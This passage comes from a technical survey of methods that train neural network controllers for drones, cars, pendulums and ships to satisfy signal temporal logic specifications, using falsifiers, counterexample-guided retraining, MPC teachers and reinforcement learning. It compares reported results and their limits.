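always[1,35] (outside the wall) and eventually[32,35] (in the goal box)

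The goal box is 0.05 wide at its narrowest, so no trajectory can score above 0.025, half that width. With α = 100, the setting used for the vehicle, the smooth approximation of the minimum and maximum could be off by as much as 0.036, which is more than the highest possible score. Yaghoubi therefore used a sharper approximation for the quadrotor, with α = 1,000.

The network has 199 weights and biases, and the training set began with the four corners and the centre of the starting rectangle. CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 200 candidates, a total of 100,000 simulations, which took about 30,000 seconds, or eight hours. The search scored candidates by how far their trajectories strayed from a hand-made flight plan, with an added term for reaching the goal in time, rather than by robustness. One of the five trajectories still violated the specification afterwards.

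Gradient updates took over from there. During retraining, the falsifier, a simulated annealing search from the toolbox S-TaLiRo, found three counterexamples. All the gradient work, including retraining on those three, took about 1,000 seconds, or 3 per cent of the total. For comparison, Yaghoubi also trained a controller with CMA-ES alone, running the evolutionary search again after each counterexample:

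| | CMA-ES, then gradient updates | CMA-ES alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 31,000 s | about 86,000 s |
| Counterexamples found before stopping | 3 | 6 |

Gradient updates clearly take little computation to retrain a controller that already nearly works. The overall saving in computation is harder to interpret. Yaghoubi describes the CMA-ES-only search as maximising the lowest robustness on the sample and does not mention the flight plan, so part of the difference may come from the plan rather than the gradients. The table also compares only one training run of each kind, and CMA-ES is a random search whose running time can vary.

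The finished controller almost always commanded the largest or smallest allowed action, although nothing in its design required this. This matches the known optimal strategy for this quadrotor model, which switches between the limits. Gradients are weak at those limits, which would have made further retraining harder.

### Failures that the falsifier missed

The loop ended successfully for both quadrotor controllers because the falsifier found no more counterexamples. Yaghoubi then simulated each controller from a fine grid of starting positions, and both still violated the specification from a few positions.

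Yaghoubi describes the gradient-trained controller's violations as much smaller but gives no figure for the largest. Yaghoubi plots both controllers on a robustness scale that runs down to −0.06, and a violation of that size would be more than twice the best attainable margin of 0.025. Even a violation of 0.01 is 40 per cent of that margin. Robustness is a distance here, so −0.01 means that the quadrotor either missed the goal box by a centimetre or cut a centimetre into the wall. Both failures get the same score, although the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer.

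Neither controller met the specification, which has to hold from every start, although the algorithm had returned success for both. The falsifier missed failures even though it had only two variables to search, no noise and a simulation of less than two seconds. A grid of 50 by 50 positions needs 2,500 simulations, compared with the 100,000 used for initial training, so a grid could have replaced simulated annealing inside the loop on this problem. With six uncertain starting variables, a grid would have been impractical and the missed failures would probably have gone unnoticed.

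Yaghoubi concluded that it is difficult to train a robust controller with STL robustness as the only training signal. Later gradient-based methods add other signals, such as human demonstrations or constraints inside the network.

### Memory, demonstrations and corrections during the run

A network that receives only the current state has no record of which parts of a task it has completed. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) raises this objection to Yaghoubi and Fainekos's design and proposes recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past states from step to step.

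Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, combined a recurrent network with a different retraining loop. Their network also receives an image of its surroundings, so a counterexample is a starting state together with a layout of goals and obstacles. The loop runs as follows:

1. Train on a uniform random sample of starts and layouts.
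2. Draw more at random, keeping only those from which the controller fails, until there are enough or a limit is reached.
3. Draw a fresh uniform sample, add the new failures and train briefly on the combined set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

This loop always ends, even if failures remain. It discards the previous round's counterexamples. This keeps the training set from growing each round, but an old failure can return unnoticed. Neither the fresh sample nor the random search for counterexamples works well once few initial conditions lead to failure.

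The training loss is an average that weights violations a hundred times as heavily as extra margin on successful trajectories. In the earlier example of 990 good starts and ten failing ones, the change that improved the plain average would worsen this loss from about 0.010 to 0.030. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) uses a related loss that ignores every start whose margin already exceeds a threshold. This approach achieved high success rates in practice but provided no guarantee.

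Leung and Pavone add a second term to the loss, which penalises departures from human demonstrations. In their main test, a simulated car had to slow down inside one region for a set time, then stop in another, and avoid an obstacle throughout. A person provided the demonstrations by driving 32 successful runs with a game controller. When trained without them, the car always passed to the right of the obstacle and could not reach the first region when that region lay to the left. Adding the demonstrations taught it to pass on either side. More counterexamples might not have fixed this problem, since small changes in the weights do not turn a route on one side of an obstacle into a route on the other.

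The last addition works while the car is driving. At every time step, the program predicts the rest of the trajectory under random disturbances. If the expected robustness is negative, it takes up to three gradient steps on the weights of the network's output layers before choosing an action. Leung and Pavone compared several ways of controlling the car over 100 random starts and layouts:

| Control method | Success rate |
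|---|---|
| Trained network's planned actions, executed without feedback | 48% |
| Trained network with feedback | 91% |
| Direct optimisation of the actions during the run | 93% |
| Trained network with run-time gradient steps | 100% |

Five rounds of retraining therefore left a network that failed in about one run in eleven, and the run-time steps handled the remaining failures. These steps need an accurate model on board and enough time to use it. One prediction took about 100 milliseconds, which fits within this car's half-second time step but would be too slow for a drone that needs a new action every 50 milliseconds. Changing the weights at run time also complicates testing, because the weights in use at the end of a run may differ from those that the falsifier or a verifier examined. A counterexample or proof for the stored network therefore may not apply to the deployed one.

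### Gradients over a thousand time steps

All these methods send gradients back through the whole trajectory, and the gradients can vanish or explode when the trajectory is long. Hashemi and colleagues addressed this with a scheme modelled on dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Their scheme switches off the controller at most of the time steps, but only for the gradient calculation.

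The program first simulates the trajectory normally and records every action. It then randomly picks a few time steps where the action still depends on the state and the weights, and treats the recorded action as a constant at all the others. In the backward recursion for the co-states, a constant action removes the controller's contribution to A(t) and sets B(t) to zero, so the co-state propagates through the physics alone at that step.

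One of the test systems, a simple car whose controller sets speed and direction directly, shows why this helps. The physics only adds a displacement to the car's position, so a frozen step leaves the co-state unchanged. If each active step multiplies the co-state by 1.1, five active steps multiply it by only about 1.6, however long the trajectory is. The resulting gradient is approximate, and the method compensates by making many small updates with different random choices of time steps.

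The random choice always includes the critical time, the moment that determines the robustness. A gradient based on one moment can be misleading, because a small change in the weights may make a different moment critical. In a one-weight example from Hashemi and colleagues, raising the weight from 0.497 to 0.507 dropped the robustness from 8.09 to −6.15. When a weight update doesn't help, the method repeatedly shortens it. If that doesn't work either, the method switches to a smoothed robustness that takes every time step into account.

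Hashemi and colleagues tested the scheme on the car with longer and longer tasks, enlarging the map in proportion. They stopped any attempt that had not succeeded after 8,000 updates:

| Time steps | Ordinary gradient ascent | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 50 | 2.5 s | 2.7 s |
| 100 | 8.7 s | 79 s |
| 500 | failed | 2,674 s |
| 1,000 | failed | 1,804 s |

At 100 steps the ordinary gradient still worked and was nine times faster, so the approximation is useful only when the exact gradient fails. Random time steps alone, without the critical time and the switch to smoothing, solved the task with 500 steps but not the one with 1,000. Every run in this comparison began from the same state, so it tests the gradients but not worst-case performance over a set of initial states.

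Other experiments did use initial sets. In one, a quadrotor had to fly past a 30-metre building and land on a moving platform, a task of 1,500 steps. The training sample set contained nine starts, the eight corners and the centre of a three-dimensional initial set. Training took 84 updates and 443 seconds. This method has no falsifier and adds no counterexamples. Hashemi and colleagues instead check the finished controller statistically by simulating it from 100,000 random starts and allowing up to nine failures. A controller may therefore pass with known failing starts, which a retraining loop would have used for further training.

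*SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) proposes a robustness score for optimising single trajectories rather than training controllers. The score distributes the gradient over time steps in a way that does not depend on the length of the task.

### Building the specification into the network

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), in *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*, identify two ways a controller trained on robustness can fail. Training may settle at a poor local optimum, or the controller may succeed from every initial condition used in training but fail from a new one. They point out that falsification reduces the second risk but cannot remove it. They instead use a final network layer, BarrierNet, that permits only actions compatible with the specification. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) develop this approach further in *Feasibility-aware Learning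 of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*.

The layer uses regions that the state must stay inside, some of which shrink over time. Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from the centre of a goal with a radius of 1 metre and has two seconds to arrive. The permitted region could begin as a disc of radius 5.5 metres around the goal and shrink to just under 1 metre by the deadline. A robot that stays inside the disc reaches the goal in time. A control barrier function turns this requirement into a limit on the current action, which becomes stricter as the robot nears the edge. At each time step, the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find an action that satisfies all such limits and is close to the one computed by the rest of the network. A separate part of the network uses the starting state to set the initial size of each disc and how fast it shrinks.

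Training now uses a new random batch of initial conditions at each gradient step instead of searching for failures. It maximises the average robustness over the batch, minus a penalty for large actions. Averaging is easier to justify here than in the earlier methods because the final layer is supposed to ensure that the controller meets the specification, so training only has to increase the margin by which it does so.

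Liu and colleagues prove that the trajectory satisfies the specification if the optimisation problem has a solution at every moment. The proof covers only STL formulas without "or", "until" or nested temporal operators. This excludes the vehicle task of Yaghoubi and Fainekos, although a designer could instead give each goal its own time window. The optimisation problem may also have no solution, because staying inside a shrinking disc can require more acceleration than the motors provide. The 2025 version therefore includes a feasibility margin and the motor limits in the robustness score, which encourages feasibility but does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes continuous control, but the simulated robots update their action every 0.1 seconds and can cross a boundary between updates.

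These gaps appeared in the experiments. The main task required a robot to reach one region within two seconds and another between two and five seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. In the 2023 version, the coefficients that control how strictly the limits tighten stayed constant during a run, and average robustness peaked at about 0.45. Letting them vary raised the peak to about 0.6, and adding the feasibility margin raised it to about 0.7. Several of the ten sample runs with constant coefficients passed through an obstacle, despite the barrier layer and a positive average robustness. All ten runs of each newer version met the task's requirements.

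Ten random runs are weak evidence that a requirement holds for a whole set of initial conditions. A falsifier would provide a stronger test. Based on the proof, it should search for initial conditions from which the optimisation problem stops having a solution or the robot crosses a boundary in the time between two updates.

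## Correcting failures with a teacher: path-following cars and quadrotors

If engineers already have a slower controller that performs the task well, they can use it to correct a network that fails from certain starting states, without needing a gradient of the specification. They query the controller at the states where the network went wrong and train the network to reproduce the controller's actions. *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) uses this approach to train small networks that steer simulated cars and quadrotors along a fixed path.

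The path runs through a list of waypoints, with an initial set around the first and a target set around the last. The vehicle must stay within a fixed distance of the path, inside a corridor, until it reaches the target set. Training runs as follows:

1. Query the teacher to build a first data set of states, each labelled with the teacher's action there.
2. Train the network on the data set.
3. Run a falsifier on the closed loop. If it finds no counterexample within its budget, return the network.
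4. Otherwise query the teacher along the failing trajectories, add the new labels to the data set and go back to step 2. Give up after 25 rounds.

### Model predictive control as the teacher

The teacher is a model predictive controller (MPC), which chooses each action by planning ahead. From the current state x(0), it solves

minimise C(x(0), ..., x(k), u(0), ..., u(k−1)) over the actions u(0), ..., u(k−1)

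subject to x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for i = 0, ..., k−1

where C is a cost and k is the number of steps in the plan. The controller applies only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Constant replanning corrects errors in earlier plans, but it is slow. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, timed an MPC that swings up and balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. One plan took 114 milliseconds on average and 733 at worst, so the MPC could reliably act only 1.4 times per second. A network trained to imitate it needed less than a millisecond.

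The cost that Clavière and colleagues use is the distance between the vehicle's planned final position and a target waypoint, plus a penalty for large actions. To choose the target waypoint, the program finds the waypoint nearest to the vehicle and takes one a few places further along the path. It estimates from the distance and the current speed how many steps the vehicle needs to get there, and plans that far ahead. Aiming ahead makes the steering steadier, because a moving vehicle often cannot reach the nearest waypoint. The cost does not include the corridor, the initial set or the target set. Clavière and colleagues tuned it by trial and error until the vehicles followed their paths well.

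The network then minimises the squared difference between its own actions and the teacher's:

L(W) = Σ |N(xᵢ, W) − uᵢ|², summed over all labelled states xᵢ with teacher actions uᵢ

Each label concerns the action at one state, so the training gradient does not pass back through the trajectory and cannot vanish over a long task. However, the loss measures how closely the controller imitates the teacher, not whether it meets the task's requirements. A small error beside the corridor wall may cause a failure even though a much larger one in the middle may be harmless.

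### Carrying a near miss back to the starting state

A vehicle can fail by leaving the corridor or by never reaching the target. Clavière and colleagues replace the second failure with one that the falsifier can check at every moment, a velocity that points away from the current target waypoint. Both failures then mean leaving a permitted region of positions and velocities. This makes the task stricter, because a vehicle that briefly turns back and recovers now fails.

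The falsifier combines random starts with gradient steps:

1. Draw a random start from the initial set and simulate. If the trajectory fails, record the start and draw another.
2. If it passes, find the critical point, which is the state x(t*) closest to the boundary of the permitted region, and the direction d from there to the boundary.
3. Convert d into a direction for the starting state and move the start a small distance that way.
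4. If a coordinate of the new start lies outside the initial set, reset it to the nearest permitted value. Simulate again.
5. After a set number of steps without a failure, draw a new random start.

Step 3 uses the sensitivity matrix S(t) already familiar from gradient-based falsification, with

S(0) = I,  S(t+1) = A(t)S(t)

where A(t) is the derivative of one closed-loop step with respect to the state. The start moves in the direction S(t*)ᵀd.

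Suppose a car follows a straight path in a corridor that extends 1 m to each side. Its state is its offset y from the centre line and its heading θ, scaled so that y(t+1) = y(t) + θ(t). The controller changes the heading by −0.2y − 0.5θ at each step, which gives θ(t+1) = −0.2y(t) + 0.5θ(t). If the car starts at y = 0.5 and θ = 0.3, its offsets at steps 0 to 3 are 0.5, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.715 m. The car stays inside the corridor and comes closest to the edge at step 2, when it is 0.15 m away.

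The first row of S(2) is (0.8, 1.5), so the offset at step 2 grows by 0.8 for each unit of starting offset and by 1.5 for each unit of starting heading. A step of length 0.17 in this direction moves the start to y = 0.58 and θ = 0.45. If the initial set allows headings only up to 0.4, the program resets θ to 0.4. The offset at step 2 is then 0.8 × 0.58 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.064 m, and the car has left the corridor. The prediction is exact here because the example is linear. For a real vehicle it is accurate only near the simulated trajectory, so the falsifier has to recompute the matrix after every step.

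The recursion requires the vehicle's equations. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, do without them by training a separate network on pairs of neighbouring simulations to predict how far the start must move to shift a later state by a given amount. They pick a point in the unsafe region and repeatedly move the start to bring the trajectory closer to it. On 20 systems with neural network controllers, this search used fewer simulations on average than S-TaLiRo, the toolbox that Yaghoubi and Fainekos used. On one four-variable system, it averaged 6 simulations and S-TaLiRo averaged 98. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it leaves out the simulations used to train the predictor. Goyal and colleagues also stopped their search after 50 simulations and S-TaLiRo after 100 or 150, so an unsuccessful run added fewer simulations to their method's average.

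### Gradient search against random sampling

Clavière and colleagues tested their falsifier on controllers saved at various points during training. They ran gradient search for 250 iterations and uniform sampling from 250 random starts. For the cars, they also tried a grid that split each of the four state variables into four divisions, giving 256 cells. The same grid for a quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, would have almost 17 million cells.

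The quadrotor results strongly favour gradient search. Uniform sampling found no failures in any of the ten controllers, while gradient search found between 7 and 47 in each. If more than 1.2 per cent of a controller's starts had led to failure, 250 random draws would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. Failures were therefore probably rare, yet for one controller almost a fifth of the gradient search's simulations ended in failure. Using gradients also added little time, as both searches took about two minutes per controller.

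The cars gave a more mixed picture. These five of the 13 controllers show the range:

| Car controller | Failures found by gradient search | By uniform sampling | By the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 24 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 54 | 44 | 5 |

Gradient search found the most failures in 11 of the 13 controllers. In five of those, neither of the other searches found any. But uniform sampling did better on controllers 10 and 11, and a loop that relied on gradient search alone could have returned controller 11 as a success.

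Clavière and colleagues do not explain these two cases. One likely reason is that gradient steps use up simulations that could have tested new starts. If each descent takes ten steps, 250 simulations include only about 23 random starts. This is a poor use of simulations when nearly a tenth of all starts fail, as with controller 10, or when the descents lead to near misses that never become failures. Gradients may also be unreliable for some networks. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) runs a derivative-free particle swarm search alongside gradient search, partly because saturated neurons can make gradients vanish. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) tested local gradient search on a steam condenser and found it useful when combined with a sampler or a global optimiser.

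Several descents can end in the same small failing region, so 47 counterexamples may represent far fewer than 47 different faults.

### From a failing trajectory to new labels

After a failure, the program queries the MPC at the states along the failing trajectory. It keeps the states where the MPC's action differs enough from the network's and adds them to the data set with the MPC's actions as labels. States close to the trajectory usually lead to failure as well, so the MPC can label those too.

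The teacher has to label states from the network's own trajectories because the teacher's trajectories contain few mistakes to recover from. A network trained only on the teacher's trajectories may make a small error, reach a state unlike any in its data and make a larger error there. *SD-DPC* (2026) measured this effect with a controller fitted to a teacher's actions in an obstacle-avoidance task. The controller's actions differed from the teacher's by at most 0.08 at states the teacher visited, but by up to 0.35 at states the controller reached itself. It violated the obstacle constraint in 60.8 per cent of the scenarios.

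The general remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It runs the current controller, asks an expert for the right action at the states visited, adds these labels to all earlier data and retrains. For linear systems, *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (2022) proves that a related scheme produces a stable controller that satisfies its constraints, given enough data. Clavière and colleagues adapt DAgger by taking new labels only from trajectories that violate the requirement, which reduces calls to the slow teacher.

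Like Yaghoubi and Fainekos, they keep the old data so that retraining does not undo correct behaviour. But a car starts with 200 labelled states and gains 100 per round, so after ten additions, five sixths of its data come from failures. The loss weights all labels equally, so errors on the original examples count for less and less. Like Yaghoubi's algorithm, the loop does not recheck every initial condition that failed earlier before it returns the network.

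De Baecke and colleagues reduce the number of teacher queries in another way. Their network predicts both an action and the time the pendulum will take to reach its goal. On a time-optimal trajectory, the predicted time should fall by one time step at each step. Where it stalls or jumps, the program queries the MPC at nearby states, and more often at early ones because early errors affect the rest of the trajectory. This method matched ordinary DAgger with less than half the data and about a third of the training time. It needs no written specification, but it could in principle miss errors when the network is wrong about both its action and the remaining time.

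### How often training succeeded

For each vehicle, Clavière and colleagues chose five pairs of initial and target sets and generated five random paths for each pair. They picked the size of every network at random. Success meant the falsifier found no counterexample within its fixed budget.

| | Cars | Quadrotors |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 25 | 25 |
| Successful | 20 | 24 |
| Successful within five rounds | 16 | 24 |
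| Stopped at the 25-round limit | 5 | 1 |

Six of the 44 successful networks passed in the first round, without any retraining. The other 38 needed counterexamples, though usually few. The slowest success, a car controller, took 21 rounds.

Clavière and colleagues did not investigate the six unsuccessful runs, but a narrow first layer may explain the five that involved car networks. All five of those networks had only three or four neurons in the first layer. Four other networks with first layers that narrow succeeded, though two of them took 12 and 21 rounds. All 16 networks with a wider first layer succeeded.

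A first layer of three neurons is restrictive for this car because it reduces the four state variables to three weighted sums. Some change in the state therefore leaves all three sums, and so the network's action, the same, even if the teacher would act differently. This may not matter on a gentle path. One network with a single layer of three neurons succeeded in four rounds on the straightest of the car paths. The restriction also doesn't explain why the network with four neurons failed. Still, a wider first layer would have been an obvious thing to try before adding more data.

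The unsuccessful quadrotor had a fairly large network, with four layers of 13 to 20 neurons. But its path had the sharpest bend, with a maximum curvature of 1.52, about twice that of the next sharpest.

### Counterexamples and coverage on a flying robot

Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that Clavière and colleagues identify failures only by distance from the reference path. A network may depart from the teacher's behaviour and still meet the requirement, or even do better, for example by overshooting less. Dang and colleagues therefore write the requirement as a signal temporal logic (STL) formula and use a falsifier to search for violations of it. Their networks also receive some past measurements and actions, so they can imitate a teacher that has memory.

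They divide the state space into a grid of equal-sized cells and keep at most one sample per cell. The first samples come from teacher trajectories that start throughout the initial set. When the falsifier finds a failing trajectory, the program selects states on it that lie in empty cells, preferring cells next to filled ones. It then runs the teacher from these states and stores the resulting trajectories. Clavière and colleagues collect single actions along a failed path, whereas this method also records how the teacher continues after its first correction.

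Training can end when the falsifier finds no counterexample or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The grid adds a third way to stop, with the message "Counter-examples do not add new data", which means that the network still fails but only passes through cells that already contain data. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a grid that is too coarse. The same result could also occur because the network is too small to fit its data or because the teacher's actions do not meet the requirement, and a finer grid would not fix either problem.

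The test system is a simulated flying robot with six state variables and two thrusters, which an MPC brings to rest near the origin. The specification required the robot to stay within 15 units of rest, measured over all six variables, and to come within 2 units in at most 14 seconds and remain there. Six rounds took about two hours with a network of six hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

Dang and colleagues varied the limits in the formula and estimated the volume of settings that the network and its MPC teacher each failed to meet. The ratio of the network's volume to the teacher's is 1 when they do equally well and higher when the network does worse. It fell from 2.12 after the first round to 1.52 after the second and 1.25 after the fifth. The network soon overshot less than the teacher but had trouble holding the robot close to the origin, where the system is unstable. These ratios measure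 how demanding a requirement the network could meet, but they do not include the number of counterexamples left at the end. With only one test system, it is also hard to judge how much the grid contributed.

### When the teacher is wrong

Imitation can correct a failure only if the teacher would have avoided it. The MPC of Clavière and colleagues minimises the distance to a waypoint ahead and the size of its actions, so it can leave the corridor if that lowers its objective. Aiming several waypoints ahead tends to make a vehicle cut the corner on a sharp bend. This might explain the unsuccessful quadrotor run, although no one has tested it.

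The teacher in *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) returns a set of allowed actions for every state. The teacher must be correct, meaning that any controller that always chooses from these sets satisfies the specification. Every failing trajectory therefore contains at least one state where the controller's action lies outside the allowed set, so a counterexample always supplies a new label.

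This guarantee doesn't hold if the teacher is incorrect. The network may match the teacher at every state of a failing trajectory, so the program finds nothing to add and the failure remains. Or the teacher may choose a different action that also ends in failure, so retraining replaces one failing behaviour with another. In either case, the loop could run all 25 rounds without revealing that the teacher was incorrect.

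Allowing a set of actions also makes the network's task easier than requiring it to copy one exact action. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues allow any action that lowers the MPC's remaining cost at least a chosen fraction as fast as the MPC does (a tenth in one experiment). They trained controllers made of simple weighted functions, not neural networks, to steer a car and a ducted-fan aircraft. After training with 16 labelled states for the car and 46 for the aircraft, a million random simulations and a directed search found no failures. When they fitted the same kinds of controller to the MPC's exact actions, using 10 to 1,000 teacher trajectories, the falsifier found a failure every time. Their teacher was still an MPC tuned by trial and error, so they had tested its correctness on samples but had not proved it.

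Teachers can fail even in careful recent work. De Baecke and colleagues ran their teacher, an MPC, and the finished network from 1,000 random starts. Both balanced the pendulum from 915 of them, only the MPC from 43 and only the network from 42. A simple precaution is to run the teacher from each failing start, score its trajectory with the true specification and use its labels only if the trajectory passes. Dang and colleagues' method already produces these trajectories, so scoring them would add almost no computation. If the teacher fails too, an engineer knows to change its cost function before retraining the network.

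A teacher can also give conflicting labels even when each of its plans is sound. Two nearly identical states in front of an obstacle may lead the optimiser to different solutions, one steering 20 degrees left and the other 20 degrees right. A network trained to minimise squared error is pushed towards the average, which is straight ahead. De Baecke and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to a label if its plan takes longer to reach the goal than the plans from neighbouring states. Removing these weights noticeably increased the failure rate. The weights do not help when both routes are equally fast.

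Finally, a teacher can satisfy the specification by too small a margin for an imperfect copy to do the same. In the obstacle task of *SD-DPC*, the teacher cleared the obstacle by 0.06 on the scale used there, but with an imitation error of 0.35, guaranteeing safety required a margin of at least 1.05. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, propose controlling both the imitation error and the teacher's margin. To limit the error, they bound how quickly the network's output can change and use that bound to decide how closely to space the training states. To provide the margin, they suggest using a robust MPC as the teacher, since it plans to tolerate errors up to a known size. The bound can require very dense data, so they also train the network on how the teacher's action changes with the state, which allows wider spacing.

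## Falsification inside reinforcement learning: ships that must obey traffic rules

Reinforcement learning can train controllers for problems that have neither a reliable teacher nor a useful gradient through the physics. A program simulates the closed loop, assigns a numerical reward at each time step, and changes the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Counterexamples affect which scenarios are used for training, but not the formula for changing the weights.

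The studies below mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During training, the network returns a probability distribution over actions and the program draws one from it. The program then estimates the action's advantage A, the amount by which the later reward exceeded expectations. If r is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, PPO maximises the average over all recorded time steps of

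min( rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

where "clip" restricts r to the given range. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier brings no further gain, which discourages large changes based on one batch of simulations.

### From a trained opponent to a falsifier

An early way to produce hard scenarios was to train an opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to push a simulated robot off balance. They trained the two networks in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned, and set the opponent's reward to the negative of the controller's. The opponent had to keep training because the controller could otherwise adapt to its particular pattern of pushes. A designer also has to limit the opponent's force, because too much could make success impossible.

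Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each of five tasks. Training against an opponent raised the average reward in four tasks, even in tests without any pushing, and the fifth was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The result is weaker when comparing only the best controller from each method. The best controllers trained against an opponent earned clearly higher rewards for two walking robots, but slightly lower rewards for a hopper and a swimmer.

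In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) replaced the opponent with a falsifier. They argued that some requirements, such as a ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic, are hard to turn into an opponent's reward but easy to write in temporal logic. They tested a much simpler requirement, that a car following another on a motorway must never collide or drive backwards.

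The falsifier chooses the leading car's starting position, starting speed and acceleration over time. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws scenarios from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness, fits the distribution to them and draws again. To exclude hopeless starts, the cars begin at least a safe distance apart:

s = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + 0.3 v_f

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars in metres per second, a is the maximum braking of 10 m/s², and 0.3 seconds is the reaction time. A car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s needs 25 + 9 = 34 metres.

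Training ran for 200,000 steps without interference, since early interference slowed learning. After that, the falsifier supplied ten new scenarios every ten training iterations. Wang and colleagues trained ten controllers per method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios based on recorded German motorway traffic and on random ones. These are the average collision rates:

| Training method | Braking assistant, recorded traffic | Braking assistant, random traffic | Cruise control, recorded traffic | Cruise control, random traffic |
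|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| PPO with a trained opponent | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| PPO with a falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

The falsifier clearly helped, although 0.015 per cent still means about four collisions per braking controller. Wang and colleagues attribute its advantage to the fact that a trained opponent looks for low reward, which need not mean danger. That fits cruise control, where driving too slowly also lowers the reward, but not the braking assistant, whose reward is −1 for a collision or reversing and 0 otherwise. For the braking assistant, a more likely explanation is that the opponent learns nothing from a near miss, which scores 0, whereas the falsifier uses robustness, which measures how close the near miss came to a collision.

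### Correcting a finished controller

In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta tried to remove the remaining failures from controllers that PPO had already trained to a high reward. Their falsifier fits a separate statistical model to each predicate in the requirement. When the simulator's random seed is fixed, it also excludes the region around each counterexample from the rest of the search.

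*Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021) compares this search with random sampling, using 200 trials for each. On a simulated lunar lander, the search found about 41 counterexamples on average, while random sampling found fewer than two. On a two-legged walker, where failures were common, the search averaged 41 and random sampling averaged 36.

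To correct the failures, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta find the first violation on each failing trajectory and train an auxiliary network from the states just before it. They then use a PPO-style update to make the original controller more likely to choose the auxiliary network's actions near those states. They compared this local correction with three controllers trained from scratch, all with a penalty for violations. The table gives the number of failures found afterwards:

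| Training | Cart and pole | Pendulum | Walker | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without counterexamples | 179 | 89 | 45 | 42 |
| From scratch, on counterexamples only | 52 | 102 | 145 | 18 |
| From scratch, on original data and counterexamples | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Local correction of the original controller | 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

Training only on counterexamples left the walker with more than three times as many failures as training without them, because the network never learned the original controller's ordinary behaviour. Local correction took 20,000 to 80,000 extra training steps, while training from scratch on the combined data took one to eight million. The pendulum result is unclear because the table lists 89 failures after correction but the text reports none.

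*Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, later extended the method to several controllers acting together. The 2021 version of the method cannot handle requirements about the order or timing of events, and traffic rules at sea include such requirements.

### A traffic rule with a condition

Müller and colleagues train a controller to steer a ship on the open sea with one other ship present. Each ship has five state variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The controller sets the forward and angular acceleration. The timings and reward values below come from the 2025 preprint, and the training budget and results come from the journal version (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, July 2026).

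The international collision regulations distinguish three encounters between ships under power. The ships may be crossing, meeting head-on, or one may be overtaking the other. A ship that has to give way must make a visible change of course, while a ship with right of way must hold its course and speed. Müller and colleagues use the three rules under which the controlled ship gives way, and write all of them in one form:

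always ( persistent encounter ⇒ eventually[50 s, 120 s] (required turn made) and eventually[50 s, 190 s] (no longer on a collision course) )

An encounter depends on the ships' relative positions and headings, and on whether they are on a collision course. Two ships are on a collision course if circles of radius 450 metres around them would overlap within 420 seconds at their present course and speed. The encounter is persistent once it has lasted 50 seconds. The controlled ship then has 70 seconds to turn by 20 degrees, to starboard unless it is overtaking. From a straight course, the turn takes about 53 seconds at the maximum angular acceleration, so the ship has to begin within about 17 seconds.

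The arrow means "implies", and "A implies B" means "not A, or B". The rule therefore also holds if no encounter ever occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. A controller could comply perfectly by staying away from all other ships, without ever learning to give way.

### Driving the search towards an encounter

Vacuous satisfaction also misdirects a falsifier's search. Under the usual definition, the robustness of "A implies B" is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B), which combines the distance from an encounter and the quality of the manoeuvre in one number. Müller and colleagues avoid this with interface-aware STL, which scores A and B separately. The input robustness ρ_in is positive when there is no encounter and falls towards zero as an encounter gets closer. The output robustness ρ_out measures how well the ship meets its obligation once an encounter has occurred.

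The falsifier then looks for the other ship's sequence of accelerations, written u_A, that minimises

M + ρ_in, if no persistent encounter occurs

ρ_out, if one does

where M is a number large enough to make any scenario with an encounter score lower than any without one. The following invented scores show the difference:

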